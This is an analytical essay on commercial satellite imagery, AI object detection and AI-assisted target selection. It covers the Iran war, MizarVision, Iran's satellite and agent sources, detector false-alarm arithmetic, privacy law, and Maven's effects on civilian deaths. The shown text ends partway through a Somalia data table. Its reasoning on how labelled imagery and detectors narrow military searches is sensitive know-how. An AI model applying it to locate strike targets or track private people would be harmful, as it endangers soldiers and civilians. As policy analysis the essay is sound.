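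Ollie Ballinger, the geographer who maps destroyed buildings from free radar data, and the journalist Zach Toombs made the political argument in a November 2026 opinion article. According to *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), an account of the article in the Ukrainian military news outlet Militarnyi, they pointed out that the restrictions covered Gaza and southern Lebanon as well as US bases. They also argued that these companies are under strong pressure to comply with a government request because the US government is their largest customer. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, added that competitors, including Chinese ones, soon offered pictures of the same places. If O'Connell is right, the restrictions can cut off journalists and aid groups without stopping attackers from getting images.

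This view implies that broad and indefinite holds should end. A 2020 update to the US licensing rules already promises that any restriction will cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary. Some supporters also want satellites that no government funds. Bill Greer, who once worked for the imagery company Maxar, co-founded Common Space, a non-profit organisation that plans a satellite for journalists and humanitarian groups. It still has to raise the money, find a country outside US control to host it, and devise safeguards against abusers. The need for safeguards is a concession, since Common Space would also have to deny its pictures to some people.

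### AI-processed open data works as a weapon

Supporters of restriction object to a particular product more than to satellite pictures in general. The US House of Representatives' Select Committee on China (2026) made their case in a letter from its chairman, John Moolenaar, to Hegseth. Moolenaar accepts that commercial imagery can serve the public interest, but he sees danger in nearly live pictures that show a base in active combat and label the type, number and location of valuable equipment. He calls such a product "targeting data for enemy forces".

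Moolenaar's example is MizarVision, a Chinese company that uses AI to label satellite pictures. It posted images of a Saudi air base showing the same types of aircraft that Iran hit there a month later. Moolenaar suspected that the European company Airbus had taken the pictures, and he wanted it to hold back imagery as Planet had. Airbus denied the allegation to Defense One (*US must adjust to Iran's use of commercial satellite photos*, 2026). Moolenaar's suspicion depends partly on the claim that Chinese satellites can't take such sharp pictures, but resellers list 30 cm pictures from China's SuperView NEO-1 fleet.

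The labels matter because they replace skilled work. Aleena Saif Ullah, an international relations scholar, argues in Asia Times that automated object detection cuts the time from a satellite's pass to a usable military report from days to hours. An army that could already buy the images no longer needs analysts to interpret them. Ullah concedes that public evidence doesn't show whether the Chinese posts guided any Iranian strike.

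In *The Remote Sensing Revolution Threat*, Townsend (2021), then a lieutenant colonel in the US Army, gives the best argument for acting at the source. Townsend points out that an army can declare a no-fly zone and treat any drone inside it as hostile, but can't do the same in orbit. Satellites belonging to dozens of countries and companies cross every war zone each day, and the United States could hardly attack those of its own firms and allies, so the remaining option is to control what the owners release.

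Townsend also explains why pictures taken after an attack can help the attacker. In January 2020 Iranian missiles hit al-Assad, an air base in Iraq that US forces used, and Planet released detailed pictures the same day. The pictures let Iran compare where its missiles landed with where it had aimed them. Without them, Iran would have had only scattered eyewitness reports, because neither Iraq nor the United States would have let Iranian aircraft fly over the base. But Townsend admits that the same pictures calmed speculation by showing the public how limited the damage was, and that Iran did not strike again.

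Planet gave a similar reason for its limits during the Iran war. It told customers it wanted to stop adversaries from using its pictures to target allied personnel and civilians, according to Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026). Its first hold on images lasted 96 hours and did not cover Iran itself (Al-Monitor, 2026). This fits the stated purpose, since most of the people Planet wanted to protect were at bases in neighbouring countries. Planet later extended the hold to Iran and, at the US government's request, made it indefinite.

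Supporters propose several policies:

- Moolenaar wants Airbus to accept voluntary limits and to deny Chinese customers imagery that endangers US troops.
- Townsend wants tighter regulation of US companies, together with reciprocal agreements under which allied countries would restrain theirs.
- Ullah thinks national rules can't reach a Chinese company that buys from suppliers outside the United States, and calls for an international agreement that includes China.
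- The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government.

According to The Washington Times, Kari Bingen, who directs the aerospace security project at CSIS, told a House subcommittee that US companies had withheld sensitive images while Chinese companies kept supplying similar data to adversaries. O'Connell sees much the same fact as a reason to doubt the restrictions. Supporters of restriction can see it as a reason to pursue the Chinese suppliers. In May 2026 the United States sanctioned three of these suppliers, including MizarVision.

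The US military is divided. General Chance Saltzman, who leads the US Space Force, told a conference in April 2026 that the growing difficulty of hiding wartime operations is "just the way it is", regardless of what officers tell companies to do. He wants war games to include an enemy that buys commercial imagery. General Stephen Whiting, head of US Space Command, told reporters that forces must learn to operate while the rest of the world watches almost around the clock. Both generals take the danger seriously but expect the armed forces to adapt to it.

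### Weak actors have gained less than it seems

Sceptics begin by questioning the claims of companies that sell the new tools. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, MizarVision's website claims that it tracked the US military build-up "months in advance" of the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Yet analysts say the operation caught Beijing off guard. The company may have exaggerated, or it may have seen the forces gather without anyone in China learning what they would do. In either case, counting ships and aircraft did not warn Beijing that the operation was coming.

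Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, thinks Chinese intelligence feels pressure after such failures and that one way to deal with it is to have companies advertise how much they can see. Another Chinese company, Jing'an Technology, posted and later deleted what it called a recording of two US stealth bombers talking to each other. US officials and former analysts doubt that such firms can penetrate the communications of stealth aircraft.

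Like Wilder, Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, concludes that MizarVision's posts are weak evidence of what Chinese intelligence can do. MizarVision owns no satellites and won't say whose pictures it uses for any given post. The newsletter argues that it repackaged other companies' images, and that its silence let audiences imagine a remarkable Chinese spying capability. Wilder sees a state trying to look strong, while Pekingnology sees a start-up looking for attention.

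The other half of the argument, which Wilder and the doubtful officials did not make, is that states still have better sources. CSIS argues that OSINT narrows the gap but leaves the United States with overwhelming strengths in secret collection and in combining different sources. The US intelligence agencies had a budget of $101.1 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Anyone can buy a picture of a missile launcher, but private investigators could not have collected the phone calls from which the MH17 court learned who had ordered the launcher. Even Townsend, who fears commercial satellites, expects purpose-built national systems to outperform them.

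Sceptics can also question whether open data caused the attacks attributed to it. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any US supplier, and saw no clear reason why they would. Iran had its own satellite pictures, and after examining them the Washington Post reporter Evan Hill judged its targeting "quite good". The Washington Post had also reported that Russia was giving Iran targeting information. An armed group or a smaller state may therefore appear to have used open data when a stronger ally supplied the intelligence. This possibility also complicates the Houthi case. Even when a weak actor knows a target's location, it still needs a weapon that can hit it.

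Few of these people name a policy, but their argument implies a modest one. Governments shouldn't rewrite the rules for a whole market because of a company's advertising. They should keep investing in secret collection and take ordinary precautions. Hegseth described one such precaution when reporters asked about adversaries sharing intelligence with Iran, saying "ultimately we move things around". CSIS would add restrictions only temporarily and in narrowly defined high-risk situations, because broad ones could send customers to other countries' companies and cause the United States to lose its influence over the market.

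Some officials share these doubts but still worry. One who tracks foreign technology told the Washington Post that the main concern is the intent, even if the capability isn't there yet. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, pointed out that private companies let Beijing help a partner while denying any part in it. Even a product with exaggerated capabilities could be useful for that.

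### Private people lose most

Privacy advocates think the debate about satellites leaves out the people with the least protection. An air force can scatter its aircraft, build shelters and use decoys, but a private person can't easily change their face, home address or route to work, and usually doesn't know that anyone is looking. Commercial satellites can't recognise a face, but phone records, social media and face search, which finds other pictures of the same person online, can lead to a name.

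They first disagree with the definition of OSINT, which depends only on whether data is available. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that information remains subject to the expectations of the setting in which people shared it. A patient tells a doctor things that the doctor may not pass to an employer. Someone who posts a holiday photograph for friends has likewise not agreed to its use in a facial recognition search engine. If Nissenbaum is right, some uses of a record may be unacceptable even if anyone can obtain the record.

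Removing names doesn't help much either. The law professor Paul Ohm argued in *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010) that privacy law relied too heavily on anonymising data, because someone with a second set of records can often match the two. A phone record without a name still shows where the phone is at night. Ohm concluded that lawmakers should stop treating data as safe just because the names are gone.

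AI makes this worse by removing the work of searching. In *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about a GPS tracker on a suspect's car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were practical. Following one person for a month took a team of officers, so the police saved it for important cases. A stalker or an employer faced the same obstacle. When software does the matching, people lose that protection even though no law has changed and no new fact about them has become public.

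The proposed remedies are privacy laws and limits on products. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, called in a 2018 essay for a complete ban on face recognition. They argued that people can't hide or replace their faces, that cameras and collections of named photographs already exist, and that rules allowing some uses would gradually expand to allow others. They also argued that consent doesn't protect people when nobody can foresee how others will use the data.

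Regulators have taken narrower steps. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the data broker X-Mode and its successor, Outlogic, from selling sensitive location data, which can reveal visits to clinics and places of worship. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, a US face-search company, €30.5 million for building an illegal database of faces. The American Civil Liberties Union had sued Clearview in Illinois, and under a 2022 settlement the company stopped offering its database to most private buyers. The European Union's AI Act forbids building face-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet.

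The campaign group Privacy International has a related worry about satellites. Its *The new space race is already a war race* argues that private companies supply governments and armed forces under exclusive contracts, while the public can't use the most advanced capabilities. On this account, the supposed openness is lopsided, because ordinary people can observe far fewer institutions than can observe them.

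### Where the views are compatible

Villanueva (2026), in *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence*, distinguishes evidence, which records what happened, from operational intelligence, which helps a fighting force decide what to do next. Supporters of open access and of restriction could both accept this distinction. An old picture of a destroyed hospital is evidence, while a nearly live, labelled picture of an air-defence system, sent to selected customers, is operational intelligence.

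To place the cases in between, Villanueva, a lawyer, asks six things:

- how closely the provider is tied to a state;
- whether it supplies raw pictures or labelled ones;
- whether it tailors the service to a particular conflict;
- whether a fighting force builds the product into its operations, which he thinks matters most;
- whether access is exclusive;
- what the provider knows, or should know, about the use.

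The answers also affect the companies' safety. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, armed forces may attack an object whose use makes an effective contribution to military action if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. If a satellite company supplies data for an army's strikes, its ground station could therefore become a lawful target. How the rule applies to such companies is unsettled, according to the Lieber Institute's *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026).

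A delay would put Villanueva's distinction into practice. Sam Lair, who researches weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, told CJR that he didn't want adversaries to use commercial imagery for targeting. He thought a two-week delay solved that problem and doubted that an indefinite hold added anything. His position narrows the dispute but doesn't end it, because even Planet's first hold of 96 hours was longer than the 72 hours Strick considers decisive. A delay also does little to protect a fuel depot, which will still be there in two weeks. Images of damage are a harder case because journalists and attackers want the same images for opposite reasons, as at al-Assad.

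Privacy advocates and investigators each need to make exceptions for the other. Investigators identified the Russian brigade that the MH17 launcher came from partly through soldiers' own posts, and a strict privacy rule could have protected those soldiers from scrutiny. European data protection law requires member states to provide exemptions for journalism. Bellingcat, for its part, partly concealed the identities of the officers it described. Neither measure restrains a stalker who uses the same methods.

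Privacy advocates also want some of the same protections as people whose main concern is troops, because soldiers carry phones with the same apps as everyone else. A 2024 US law protects both soldiers and civilians by barring data brokers from transferring Americans' sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control.

Sceptics and supporters of restriction may disagree mostly about when the capability will arrive. Townsend predicted in 2021 that, before 2030, satellites would provide sharp pictures of the whole globe at all times. A sceptic can accept that forecast and still think that companies selling such a service in 2026 are exaggerating.

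### Five questions on which they disagree

1. Does AI help weaker actors find military targets? If it shows them targets they would otherwise have missed, the case for restricting the data is much stronger. If they mostly rely on scouts, allied spies or bases that everyone already knows about, the sceptics are right and keeping the data open costs little.

2. Does machine selection make strikes more accurate? If software reliably picks lawful targets, a weak force with open data becomes more dangerous, which favours restriction. States with secret data and better weapons may gain even more, as the sceptics would expect. If the software often picks the wrong people or buildings, civilians pay for the errors, which favours limits on the products and outside checks on the strikes.

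3. How far can AI expose a private person? This depends on how well it can tell where a photograph was taken, put a name to a face and follow someone's movements. Cheap and reliable results would favour the privacy advocates. Poor results on ordinary people and ordinary streets would weaken their case, but they would also weaken the investigators who use the same tools.

4. Does AI help verification more than it helps fabrication? Open access can check a government only if the public can tell a real picture from a fake. If verification keeps ahead, Strick, Tripp and Ballinger have the better argument. If fakes win, outsiders' findings lose their authority, and the advantage returns to governments with secret sources of their own.

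5. Do access controls work? If holding back satellite pictures really keeps them from attackers, Moolenaar and Townsend gain, and if buyers simply change suppliers, O'Connell and Ballinger do. For AI models and personal data, effective limits would support the privacy advocates' remedy. Ineffective ones would leave the harm they describe in place without a cure. The answer for satellites may differ from the answer for personal data, so one of these groups could be right about its own field and wrong to extend the lesson to the other.

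## Whether AI helps weaker actors find military targets

Supporters of restriction rely heavily on the example of MizarVision, a Chinese company that posted AI-labelled pictures of a Saudi air base before Iran hit it. The example is strong evidence only if Iran used the posts and they led it to targets it would otherwise have missed.

### What MizarVision published

MizarVision was founded in Hangzhou in 2021. The Chinese state owns 5.5% of it, a small stake by Chinese standards. Its software marks aircraft, ships and air-defence systems in satellite pictures, and the company posts many of the results free on Weibo, a Chinese social network. In *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran*, Zwartz and Calderwood (2026) counted at least half a dozen posts about Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia in the week before the war. The dates below come from their article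 for Australia's ABC, Asia Times and a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima.

| Date (2026) | What the post showed |
|---|---|
| 2 February | An Iranian drone carrier, with no location given |
| 24 February | Patriot air-defence systems at Prince Sultan |
| 26 February | F-22 fighters at Ovda in Israel, US carrier groups in the Arabian Sea, radar aircraft at Prince Sultan |
| 27 February | Dozens of aircraft at Prince Sultan |
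| 13 March | F-22s at an Israeli base, photographed by Chinese satellites |
| March | Maps of US bombers flying from a British air base to the Mediterranean |

The war began on 28 February. Less than 48 hours after the post of 27 February, Iran struck Prince Sultan Air Base and fatally wounded a US service member. MizarVision kept posting images, which showed damage at Al Udeid base in Qatar, a THAAD missile-defence battery being repositioned in Jordan, and refuelling aircraft in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The pictures of damage could have helped Iran correct its aim, which is what Townsend feared after the al-Assad strike of 2020.

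Outside the Gulf, the company also posted about a Taiwanese chip factory, an Australian frigate's route through Asia and a new hangar at a Pakistani air base. The Wall Street Journal could not verify the company's claims about US forces.

### Where its data came from

MizarVision does not disclose its suppliers. Some of its images appear to come from the US company Vantor and from Airbus, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and Chinese state media have said that it used Planet's. Vantor said that it sells nothing to Chinese entities. Planet said that MizarVision was not a client and that it had checked the wartime images and found none of its own. MizarVision could have obtained Western images through a reseller or from an old archive, without buying them directly from the companies.

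A person in China's private defence industry who knows MizarVision's platform told the newspaper that the software analyses publicly available Western pictures and has no real-time access to US sources. Fedasiuk, the American Enterprise Institute analyst, thinks MizarVision buys a lot of imagery from Jilin-1, a Chinese fleet of more than 150 satellites. Chinese state media say Jilin-1 can revisit any place up to 40 times a day. If Fedasiuk is right, MizarVision could have produced most of its posts without any Western pictures.

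A satellite picture shows an aircraft in one place at one moment, so the bomber maps must draw on another source. The flight paths probably come from the ADS-B and AIS signals that MizarVision also processes.

Jing'an Technology, the other Hangzhou company, made larger claims on less evidence. Besides the supposed recording of two B-2 stealth bombers, it said that between late January and early February it had locked onto more than 100 US warships and dozens of aircraft, and had logged over 100,000 movements. These figures show how much data the company processed, but not how often it was right, how old each position was, or how many of the warships were in port.

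### The intelligence assessment

A source inside the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told the ABC that the Pentagon believes Iran's Revolutionary Guards use MizarVision's posts to help choose targets. The source said the Guards monitor the posts and that the labels would have helped them rank targets by importance. A US government source based in Australia separately confirmed the classified assessment. The DIA source's main argument was that Iran attacked specific equipment, and the bases where it stood, after MizarVision had identified the equipment.

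That sequence is weak evidence by itself. MizarVision posted about Prince Sultan so often in the last week of February that a strike on almost any day would have come a day or two after a post. The equipment it labelled, such as radars, air-defence launchers and refuelling aircraft, is also what any competent enemy would attack first. Better evidence would be an Iranian missile aimed at something only MizarVision had reported, or at an object it had mislabelled. The sources gave the ABC no such example, though the classified assessment may contain one.

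The US State Department was later more cautious about MizarVision than the DIA source had been. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 8 May, which announced sanctions on three Chinese imagery companies, says MizarVision "published open-source images" of US military activity but does not accuse it of delivering anything to Iran. The accusations against the other two companies do involve deliveries. The State Department says that The Earth Eye, a satellite maker, provided imagery to Iran, and that Chang Guang, which operates the Jilin-1 fleet, collected pictures of US and allied bases in response to Iranian requests.

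Michael Dahm, a China specialist at George Washington University's Elliott School who has not seen the intelligence, finds the free posts suspicious because giving pictures away is bad business. If the posts continue, he would suspect that someone is paying for them. He thinks China's government or military may be behind them, to shape opinion and disrupt US deployments. That would be a hostile purpose, but it would not make the posts useful for aiming a missile.

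### Iran's other sources

Iran had a satellite that could photograph the same things. The Irish Times' *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times investigation, describes leaked Iranian military documents about TEE-01B, a satellite that The Earth Eye built and launched from China. The Revolutionary Guards agreed in September 2024 to pay about $36.6 million for it. Its pictures have a resolution of roughly half a metre, against an estimated 5 m for the Guards' previous best. A refuelling aircraft about 40 m long is about 80 pixels long in the new pictures and 8 in the old ones.

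The logs show that TEE-01B photographed Prince Sultan on 13, 14 and 15 March. On the 14th President Trump confirmed an Iranian attack on US planes there, which damaged five refuelling aircraft. The satellite also monitored bases in Jordan, Bahrain and Iraq around the time of attacks that the Guards claimed. This is much stronger evidence than MizarVision's posts, because the Guards chose where and when to point the satellite.

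The purchase also suggests that Iran wanted more than pictures. At LandInfo's list price, $36.6 million would buy new 30 cm pictures of about 125 sites every day for a year. For the same money, Iran got a satellite it could point itself and the use of a Chinese company's ground stations abroad. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, said that attackers can easily hit ground stations inside Iran but can't simply hit a Chinese one in another country. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US officials said in the first week of the war that Iran's ability to locate US forces was already degraded. The logged pictures of Prince Sultan date from the following week.

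Iran also had Khayyam, a satellite that Russia built and launched for it in 2022. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* puts the satellite's resolution at about 0.7 m.

There is good evidence that Russia has helped Iran find military targets, though the importance of that help is disputed. Bertrand, Sciutto and colleagues reported for CNN in March that Russia was giving Iran information on the locations of US troops, ships and aircraft, much of it satellite images, but that it was unclear whether any single attack depended on it. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, has confirmed the help, according to the Middle East Institute. According to a Ukrainian intelligence assessment reviewed by Reuters and reported by Ynet, Russian satellites made at least 24 surveys covering 46 sites in 11 countries between 21 and 31 March. President Zelenskyy said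 in July that such images "subsequently appear in Iran", both before strikes and afterwards to assess the damage, according to FDD's Long War Journal (2026). Both of these claims come from Ukraine, which has an interest in tying Russia to attacks on Americans.

Other reports rely on satellite orbits. According to The Yeshiva World's *CNN Reveals*, CNN found that 14 Russian satellites had flown over Prince Sultan two days before the 27 March attack, which injured 12 US soldiers. The Swiss company AURORAH did a similar analysis of 40 Iranian and Houthi attacks, according to The Yeshiva World's *RUSSIAN CONNECTION*. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about 15 times a day, so a large fleet often passes near most bases, whether or not an attack is coming. Such a count is meaningful only if satellites passed over more often before attacks than on ordinary days.

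The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites to target US bases in Middle East* repeats CNN's claim that such precise strikes would have been impossible without the Russian satellites. That is hard to accept, because the TEE-01B logs show that Iran had photographed the same base at half-metre resolution two weeks earlier.

US officials contradict each other about how much any of this mattered. Hegseth told the Senate in July that Russia and China were aiding Iran "at various levels". The next day Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that nobody's help was increasing Iran's ability to target Americans, according to Il Foglio's *US intelligence is investigating Moscow’s support for Tehran* (2026). Rubio was playing down the reports at a press conference, so his remark shouldn't count for much against the leaked documents.

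People on the ground supplied information too. Lamson says Iran has agents around the region watching US bases. One scholar told Middle East Eye that an Iranian attack on a hotel suggested somebody had gathered information locally, since satellites can't show who is staying in which building.

CJR found no evidence that Iran used any US company's pictures, but the evidence that it used Chinese ones is much stronger. Two US officials told CBS News that intelligence assessments indicated Iran had used satellite imagery from China during the war, though they could not confirm the supplier. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that Iran had obtained high-resolution pictures from Chinese companies before a July missile attack in Jordan that killed three US soldiers. Commercial satellites therefore very probably helped Iran, through private deliveries to its armed forces. No public evidence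 shows that Iran also needed MizarVision's labels.

### What Iran hit

By the end of August, Iran and the militias it backs had carried out more than 115 damaging strikes on 26 bases and other sites that held US equipment, according to an Associated Press investigation in Ynet's *First the radars, then the rest* (2026). Iran hit the radars first. Within two days of the war's start, it had struck fixed installations at Camp Arifjan in Kuwait and at the US naval base in Bahrain, and portable radars at Prince Sultan and at Muwaffaq Salti in Jordan.

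An attacker can find a fixed radar in any old picture because it stays in the same place for years, but needs recent information to find a portable one, which can move overnight. MizarVision had shown the air-defence systems at Prince Sultan four days before the war, and the strike there is the one its labels are most likely to have helped. But by then Iran had owned the TEE-01B satellite for over a year and had agents in the region, so it may not have needed the labels.

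Kasapoglu, who studies defence at the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, argues that Iran chose targets more selectively during March as it fired fewer missiles, and infers that outside imagery had improved its targeting. Iran's early attacks on radars weaken that inference, because Iran was choosing targets carefully from the start.

Many of the other targets could be found without a satellite. Vandermeersch (2026), in *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, examined four of the most heavily damaged bases for Bellingcat and found dozens of labels on Google Maps for headquarters, living quarters, gyms and fuel points. At Camp Buehring in Kuwait, Google Maps labelled the main headquarters, a gym and a self-help facility, and Iranian strikes destroyed all three. Visitors had added photographs and reviews. Vandermeersch confirmed the headquarters label by comparing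 the satellite view with a photograph published by the US military. Experts told him that such details could have informed Iranian decisions, but that Iran had other intelligence.

### Why a known base is the easy case

MizarVision's published successes are mostly at places whose location everyone already knew. False alarms do much less harm there than in a search of open country, and the size of the difference is easy to calculate. Suppose a detector catches 95% of true objects and wrongly flags 1% of empty tiles, the small squares into which it cuts a picture. If r is the share of objects it catches, f the share of empty tiles it flags and p the share of tiles that really contain an object, then

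share of alerts that are right = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

The searches differ only in p, the share of tiles that contain a target. A quarter of the tiles at the base contain an aircraft, while one tile in 10,000 across the country contains a launcher.

| Search | Tiles | Occupied | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known base | 200 | 50 | 47.5 | 1.5 | 97% |
| Whole country | 1,000,000 | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
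| Country after a tip that rules out 99% of it | 10,000 | 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |

In the last row, an informant or an intercepted radio signal narrows the search to a hundredth of the area, which raises the share of correct alerts about fiftyfold without any change to the software. Developers would have to cut the detector's false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01% to reach the same share.

Images of the whole country also cost more than images of the base. If each tile is 100 m wide, a million tiles cover 10,000 square kilometres, a little less than the area of Lebanon. Photographing that area once at 30 cm resolution would cost about $325,000 at LandInfo's list price for new images. The base covers 2 square kilometres, which fits within the cheapest order, at $812.50.

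The detector still saves one analyst years of work. Looking at a million tiles for a minute each would take more than eight working years, while checking the 10,094 alerts at the same pace would take about four working weeks. Forty analysts could check the alerts in a little over four hours. A truck-mounted launcher would have moved long before one analyst finished, but perhaps not before forty did. Used this way, AI helps an army with a large staff more than a small group with none.

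A multimodal model might remove that advantage by taking over the checking. If it kept 90% of the correct alerts and threw out 95% of the false ones, about 86 correct alerts and 500 false ones would remain. Roughly 15% would then be right, and one person could look through them all in a day. This assumes that the detector and the model make unrelated mistakes. In practice, if the detector misidentifies a water tank as a launcher, the model may well do the same.

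Large fixed objects are an exception, like the Chinese missile silos that Eveleth found without a detector. Ships are also easier to pick out than trucks, because open water has few objects to confuse them with, but they move. A carrier can sail at more than 30 knots, about 56 km/h, so two hours after a picture it could be anywhere in a circle of nearly 40,000 square kilometres. MizarVision's maps of the carriers Gerald R. Ford and Abraham Lincoln would therefore have been useful for following the build-up, but much less useful for hitting either ship.

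### How well the software scores

Researchers usually grade a detector by mean average precision. For each kind of object, they lower the alert threshold step by step, measure what share of alerts are correct and what share of the objects the detector has found, and combine these measurements into one score. They then average the scores across all kinds of object. A perfect detector scores 100%.

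The most widely used test of this kind, DOTA, contains 2,806 overhead pictures with 188,282 labelled objects in 15 broad classes, including planes, ships, harbours and large vehicles. A 2023 detector called LSKNet scored 81.85% on it, and *Strip R-CNN*, a 2025 paper, raised the record to 82.75%. Those are good scores, but DOTA's pictures come mostly from airports, ports and towns, where the objects are common. A buyer can use the scores to predict roughly how a detector will perform at a known base, but they are little help in predicting how it will perform in a search of empty countryside.

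Scores drop when the software has to name the exact type. LSKNet scored 47.87% on FAIR1M, a set of more than 15,000 pictures whose 37 classes include specific types of aircraft, ships and vehicles. FAIR1M also differs from the earlier set in other ways, so the finer classes may not explain the whole drop.

Shelby Pierson was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite pictures for the US government. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) considers the technology mature for noticing changes across wide areas and keeping watch on known kinds of object. She writes that for many analytic purposes, analysts only need to know that something is a tank. Someone choosing a target may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90, two generations of Russian tank, because the difference can have legal and military consequences. Labels that fine are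 hard to get, and they go out of date as the enemy modifies its equipment and changes its camouflage, so developers have to keep retraining the model.

Pierson wants US agencies to adopt these tools faster. Their analysts still scan most pictures by hand, which she blames more on habit and bureaucracy than on the technology. One reason she gives is that analysts answer personally for judgements that may lead to a strike, so their agencies demand extensive checks. A company like MizarVision, which posts on Weibo, can tolerate mistakes. Its labelling task is also easier than that of an army looking for hidden tanks, because there are few types of US aircraft, they are well photographed, and they are often parked on open concrete.

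Multimodal models were weaker at first. *GEOBench-VLM* (2025) tested them on more than 10,000 manually checked questions about overhead imagery, including counting objects, locating them, telling similar types apart and spotting changes over time. The best model, LLaVA-OneVision, answered 41.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-4o and about twice what guessing would give. Both models date from 2024, and later ones are far more capable, so the score is a poor guide to what an armed force could use in late 2026. The benchmark's design is still informative because it tests counting small objects and telling similar aircraft apart, the skills a military user would need most.

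### Armed groups

Iran is a poor example of the weakest actors. It has a space programme, a $36.6 million imaging satellite, agents across the Gulf and two large powers willing to help. Fighters with weapons in range of a base but no satellite would gain most from a free labelled picture. Dahm described that danger to the ABC as an image reaching someone close to a base who can act on it quickly. Iranian-backed militias fit this description, but the Associated Press count combines their strikes with Iran's, and the DIA source spoke only of the Revolutionary Guards.

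The US accusations involving armed groups concern satellite imagery and do not mention AI. According to the State Department, Chang Guang supplied the Houthis with imagery that they used to target US forces. The Financial Times reported that the imagery was also meant to help them attack international shipping in the Red Sea. In 2023 the United States accused the same company of supplying Wagner, the Russian private military company, in Ukraine. Chang Guang has denied aiding either group. Both groups had state backing, and a group without it would find it harder to get imagery from a satellite operator.

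*Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), a report by the UN's crime research institute and its counter-terrorism centre, found no clear evidence that terrorist organisations were using AI directly. It was published before ChatGPT made capable models widely available. Also in 2021, the UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the Tripoli government had used drones, and possibly autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, to hunt retreating fighters in 2020. The panel did not show that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself, and the forces using the weapons were fighting for the UN-recognised government, which Turkey was arming.

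Outside experts would also find little evidence that AI had been used to analyze images. UN panels on Libya and Yemen trace weapons largely by inspecting wreckage, serial numbers and shipping papers. A fighter who runs a downloaded detection model on a laptop leaves none of these, and one who asks a commercial chatbot about an image leaves a record only with the company that runs the chatbot.

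## Whether machine selection makes strikes more accurate

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 m away, software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video with AI, detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, Barakat, told the US radio network NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review, according to *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars (Shabibi 2026).

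If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle but couldn't identify who was in it, and the strike was a mistake. Choosing a target requires facts that an image often doesn't show, such as who uses the object, who else is nearby, and whether anything has changed since the last check.

Suppose a detector identifies the object correctly 95% of the time, the record of who uses it is correct 90% of the time, and nothing important has changed in 95% of cases. If these errors are independent, all three conditions hold in 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 81%, of cases. A perfect detector would raise that only to about 86%, so better object detection does little for a force whose records are wrong.

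### From a detection to a target

The best-documented selection system is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that it combines radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, and intercepted communications in one display, whereas commanders once consulted eight or nine systems.

A selection system then scores the candidates. An object can score higher when data from several sources match, for example when a drone films a launcher where an antenna has picked up a military radio. A person can score higher when their phone contacts and movements resemble those of known fighters.

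The next step is ranking the targets. In late 2024 the Pentagon added Claude, a general-purpose language model from the US company Anthropic, to Maven. A commander can ask for radar stations or missile batteries and get a list in order of strategic importance. The system also suggests which unit should attack and with which munitions. An officer reviews and approves the proposal on the same screen. After the strike, the software can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

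The effect on civilians depends on the reviewers as well as the software. If reviewers see N candidates, a share e of them are wrong, and the reviewers miss a share m of the wrong ones, then

wrong strikes = N × e × m.

Suppose an army reviews 100 candidates a day, 10% are wrong, and reviewers miss a fifth of the errors, so it carries out 2 wrong strikes a day. New software halves the share of wrong candidates to 5% but supplies 1,000 a day. The hurried reviewers now miss half the errors, and the army carries out 25 wrong strikes a day. If it attacks every valid candidate in both cases, the share of strikes that are wrong rises only from 2.2% to 2.6%. An army can therefore report nearly steady accuracy while killing many more people by mistake.

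### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, so strikes before and after Maven's arrival can be compared. Maven's developers had trained its first models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country, and the software reached Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts of strikes and deaths for the two years on either side of that date, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

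| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

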